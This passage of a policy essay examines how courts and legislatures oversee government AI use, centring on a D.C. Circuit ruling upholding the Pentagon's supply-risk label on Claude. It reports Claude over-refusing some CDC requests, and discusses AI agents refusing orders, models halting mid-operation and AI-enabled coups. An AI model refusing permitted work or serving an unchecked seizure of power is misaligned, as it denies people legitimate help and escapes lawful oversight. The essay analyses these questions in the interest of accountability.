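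Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, so the supplier need not be an enemy or have a bad motive. Anthropic had no way to switch off a model already in use, but it trained each new version, and the military could not keep old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI regulation.

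Judge Henderson dissented. Because the Act lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that the word means deceptive interference and does not cover a supplier that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She also thought that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic could face a designation if it ever turned down a demand.

The words "any person" give the majority a good textual argument, but its reading leaves few limits on the power. Every supplier of a frontier model trains new versions that the customer cannot fully inspect, so Anthropic stood out mainly because the Pentagon distrusted it. The distrust had some basis. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the software would keep working. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's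 Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who supported the government in the appeal, argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. But that is a reason to buy from someone else, and Lin said the Pentagon was free to do so while objecting to the wider punishment.

### How much the courts deferred

Both courts accepted that judges owe the executive deference on national security, but they disagreed about how much proof to require before deferring. Lin compared the danger officials described with their actions, and found that they had kept negotiating with the supposed saboteur. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without a slow review of each use of Claude. Its opinion, quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), called the idea of an AI model shutting down mid-operation "deeply sobering".

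The model's opacity helped the government. At the hearing in May, Judge Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the Dutch SyRI case, by contrast, the government lost because judges could not examine its risk model. The two decisions are compatible because in both, uncertainty about a system weighed against using it. The harder case will come when a military or intelligence agency wants to use an opaque model and someone objects. Judicial deference to the agency could then favour using the model, even though the judges would know just as little about it.

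On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 Act remains in force and is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

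### Who kept using Claude

The U.S. military was still using Claude for targeting and intelligence at its Middle East headquarters when the United States struck Iran the day after Trump's order, Quartz reported. This did not breach the order, which allowed a six-month phase-out. Claude was by then "widely embedded" in military and national security platforms, according to Fortune (2026), and replacing it quickly would also have carried risks. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, one expert worried that staff would go on checking for Claude's familiar mistakes while the new model made different ones.

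Civilian agencies moved faster, with the Treasury, the State Department and several others ordering their staff to stop within days. Lin's injunction lifted the ban in March but did not require agencies to resume, and it is unclear how many did. The government's central purchasing agency was still offering Claude for $1 per user until 31 October, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). Lin also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using a newer Anthropic model called Mythos.

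*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, as of 11 September, the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified work off Claude by October. Lin's ruling two weeks earlier did not prevent the move, because it let the military change suppliers.

The litigation shows that an American court can act within weeks when a company has billions of dollars at stake and knows exactly what the government did to it. It is much weaker evidence of what courts can do for the people on whom an agency uses a frontier model. People whom Claude helped to identify as targets had no part in the case, and an American under AI surveillance would probably not know enough to sue.

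### Why advanced AI could be harder to oversee

Agencies used the older systems for a median of 34 months before an adverse ruling. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could finish their work in a small fraction of that time. Suppose a benefits office has a million recipients and its agents can review 50,000 files a day, so they finish in 20 days. If someone sues on the fifth day and the judge acts as fast as Lin did, the judge will issue the injunction on day 22, two days after the agents finish. The humanities grants were an early example of such speed, since two employees with a chatbot needed only about three weeks.

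In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes can do serious harm, because they have to change their procedures and habits first. Baden-Württemberg fits this view, since no officer was using Palantir's software sixteen months after the state signed the contract. But the officials who cancelled the grants needed no new procedures, because they skipped the existing ones. Courts most need to catch agencies that ignore safeguards, and those agencies can adopt AI much faster than agencies that follow them.

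Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in defence and intelligence than in welfare, where a benefits recipient at least gets a letter. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who sued could not show that the government was about to intercept their messages. German law requires only a sufficient probability of being affected. In the United States, a secret AI surveillance programme might never reach a judge unless someone leaked it.

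A court can restore a grant or a voter's registration, even if the remedy comes late, but it cannot reverse a missile strike. The threat of irreversible harm makes interim relief easier to get in principle, but only someone who learns of the plan in time can seek it, and judges are especially reluctant to interfere with military operations.

Advanced AI could also replace officials who might refuse an unlawful order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, makes this argument. Leaders who want to seize power have always needed soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, but they would need far fewer people if AI systems loyal to them could do that work. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein makes a related argument about lawful government in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). American presidents claim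 control of the whole executive branch, but they cannot personally supervise millions of employees. AI could apply a president's preferences in every agency at once. Defenders of strong presidential power would reply that voters elected the president, not the employees.

The older cases only partly support this worry, because officials seldom refused outright. Staff warned internally about the legality of Robodebt and SAVE, and both systems ran anyway. But officials can slow an agency down. One of the men who cancelled the humanities grants testified that they had hurried so that employees could not stall. Officials also leave written objections, which became some of the best evidence in later inquiries and lawsuits. If AI agents did this work without raising or recording such doubts, challengers would lose that evidence even where no human would have refused.

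### Reasons to expect better oversight

The strongest reason for optimism is that AI can leave a fuller record than a human official does. Software can store the instructions, the data and each step it took, whereas an official may reject a claim on a hunch and write down a respectable reason afterwards. In the humanities case, the prompt and the spreadsheet of answers made discrimination much easier to prove. A model's explanation does not always describe what produced its answer, but officials cannot easily dispute the instructions they typed.

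The agency usually controls these records. The military version of Claude includes a tool that gives each prompt a risk score, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. A judge could order the Pentagon to hand them over, and the Pentagon could reply that they are secret. Better logs will therefore help most in ordinary areas of government such as benefits, policing and immigration.

AI could also reduce the cost of a lawsuit. The lawyers for Idaho's disabled residents spent 2,000 hours of their own time, partly to find out how a formula worked. A language model could now test such a formula on thousands of invented cases in an afternoon. The Australian benefits department said its staff could not read the 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year. A language model could have read them and picked out those rejecting income averaging. Agencies will have the same tools and more money to spend on them.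 Challengers probably gain more, because they started with fewer people, but only if they can get the documents. A welfare recipient could not have used AI to find rulings that were unpublished.

An agency's dependence on its suppliers might be another kind of check. Only a few companies make frontier models, and if all of them refused to support some use, the government would struggle to proceed. None of the older agencies needed an outside company's continuing consent to run a benefits formula.

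The Anthropic dispute suggests that this check is weak. The company could not detect a breach of its terms, and competitors were available. On 31 August, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to its staff AI portal, alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). One supplier's refusal led to a difficult transition of about seven months for the military. The refusal may have cost Anthropic billions of dollars in revenue, by its own estimate, and other suppliers will have noticed. Dependence on a supplier can also tie an agency to the software instead of restraining the agency, as Baden-Württemberg's contract with Palantir did.

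Another objection is that a company has no democratic mandate to decide what a government may do. People who welcomed Anthropic's limits might not welcome a supplier's refusal to help with tax collection. A supplier's limits can delay government action while a legislature decides, but they are a poor substitute for the legislature's decision.

### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a different way to replace the official who refuses an illegal order. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), they argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their users within the law, but refuse to break it even when the person in charge tells them to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would commit crimes for their users if they could get away with it. Because current models can read ordinary legal language,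 developers could train them to apply it as a human employee would, without translating statutes into computer code.

A law-following agent would differ from Anthropic's two limits, which applied to some uses that might be lawful. The Pentagon demanded all *lawful* uses, and in principle such an agent would allow them. But the two sides would soon disagree about who decides what is lawful. A soldier who refuses an order answers to a court martial, whereas a model's refusals reflect a judgement its developer trained into it, applied in thousands of cases at once.

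Robodebt shows how hard that judgement can be. If an official in May 2017 had told an agent to raise debts by averaging people's income, the agent would have found one tribunal member's ruling that this was unlawful, assuming it had access to the ruling, and a recent Ombudsman's report that raised no such objection. The Supreme Court itself split six to three over SAVE. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, where the answer is more often clear. Agents with that training might refuse to help with a coup or a massacre, but they would probably have gone along with most of the systems in the older cases, because the law on those was in dispute.

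Court orders are a more promising use because they usually leave less room for doubt than statutes. An order names the parties and the actions they must not take. In March 2025, a member of the DOGE team searched Social Security's files four days after a judge had forbidden it. An AI agent that knew of the order could have declined the search and recorded the attempt. But the agency decides what the agent sees, so an outside party would have to check that court orders reach it.

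Over-cautious agents would also cause harm. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. During an epidemic, even a short delay could matter. An agent could sometimes pause to ask a human lawyer, which does less harm than refusing, provided the lawyer is independent of the official who gave the instruction.

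Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, an agency might also argue that a supplier that trains its model to refuse certain orders has manipulated the product to deny its function, whatever its motive. The argument would be awkward when the orders are plainly unlawful, but a cautious supplier may not want to test it. A statute requiring such refusals would protect the supplier much better than a contract term does.

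### Safeguards and their costs

Some agencies in the older cases used a system before any law clearly permitted it. The direct remedy is to require authorisation before use. The EU's AI Act has required this since February 2025 for police use of live facial recognition in public places. A national law must allow the practice, each use must serve one of a few listed purposes, and a judge or independent authority must approve it. In an emergency the police can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if refused they must stop at once and delete the results. The Act exempts military and national security uses.

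Prior approval delays useful systems along with harmful ones. A missing child may be harder to find if officers have to wait for approval, which is why the emergency exception exists. Authorisation also does not guarantee that a system is lawful. Judges found fault with SyRI and hessenDATA even though each had its own statute. Prior approval works best where the legislature must specify which data and methods it permits, as the German court required.

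Public registers can help people discover government AI systems sooner. In an April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the White House's budget office told federal agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year. An annual list would have exposed Britain's visa tool years earlier, but it would not have warned the humanities grantees, because the officials started and finished their work within a month. To cover systems used that quickly, an agency would have to register them before first use and notify the people affected. Australia's privacy amendment of December 2026 may also require some disclosure. Registers take staff time, and a detailed entry can help fraudsters. An agency can reduce that risk by publishing a system's data sources and purpose while sharing the exact warning signs it checks for only with an independent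 reviewer.

Agencies usually keep using a system while a lawsuit over it is pending. An automatic pause would change this, but an adverse ruling or a failed accuracy test would be a better trigger than the lawsuit itself, because otherwise anyone could block a government programme by paying a court fee. The April 2025 memorandum contains a mild version of this pause, telling agencies to stop using high-impact AI that has not met minimum requirements, such as testing before use. However, it lets agency officials grant waivers and does not cover national security systems.

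A badly designed pause can do harm, as the backlog of home-care applications in Arkansas showed. Idaho's approach, which kept the formula running but protected people's earlier budgets, would suit many systems. For example, a state could keep checking its voter roll during a pause but not cancel any registrations based on the results. No such safeguard can undo a completed strike or a leaked database, so systems that could cause either have to be paused before their first use.

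Publishing tribunal rulings addresses the secrecy that helped Robodebt continue, and Australia's new tribunal must now publish its significant decisions. Removing names and medical details takes staff a modest amount of work, and AI can do much of it if someone checks the results. Agencies may respond by settling strong claims before a ruling, so a tribunal should also publish how often an agency concedes the same point.

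Courts that cannot tell what a system does, or whether an agency has stopped using it, need independent technical monitors. One would clearly have been useful in the Anthropic case, where the government changed its position within a week on whether a supplier can alter a model already running on military computers. A court expert with a security clearance might have settled that factual question early, and could have examined how well the Pentagon tests new versions for tampering. But cleared experts are scarce and expensive, and judges would have to guard against an expert who depends on the agency or its suppliers for future work.

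Spending limits do not depend on anyone having standing to sue. A legislature can forbid an agency to spend money on a particular use, even a secret one, and an official who ignores the ban risks personal consequences. In 2003 the US Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to look for terrorists in large collections of personal data, within about a year of the project becoming widely known. That was faster than most of the courts in the older cases, but parts of the research continued in classified programmes. A ban broad enough to cover every version of a system may also stop harmless research. Funding bans are also less effective when AI is cheap. The officials who cancelled the humanities grants needed little more than a chatbot, so the legislature would have to prohibit the use itself as well as the purchase.
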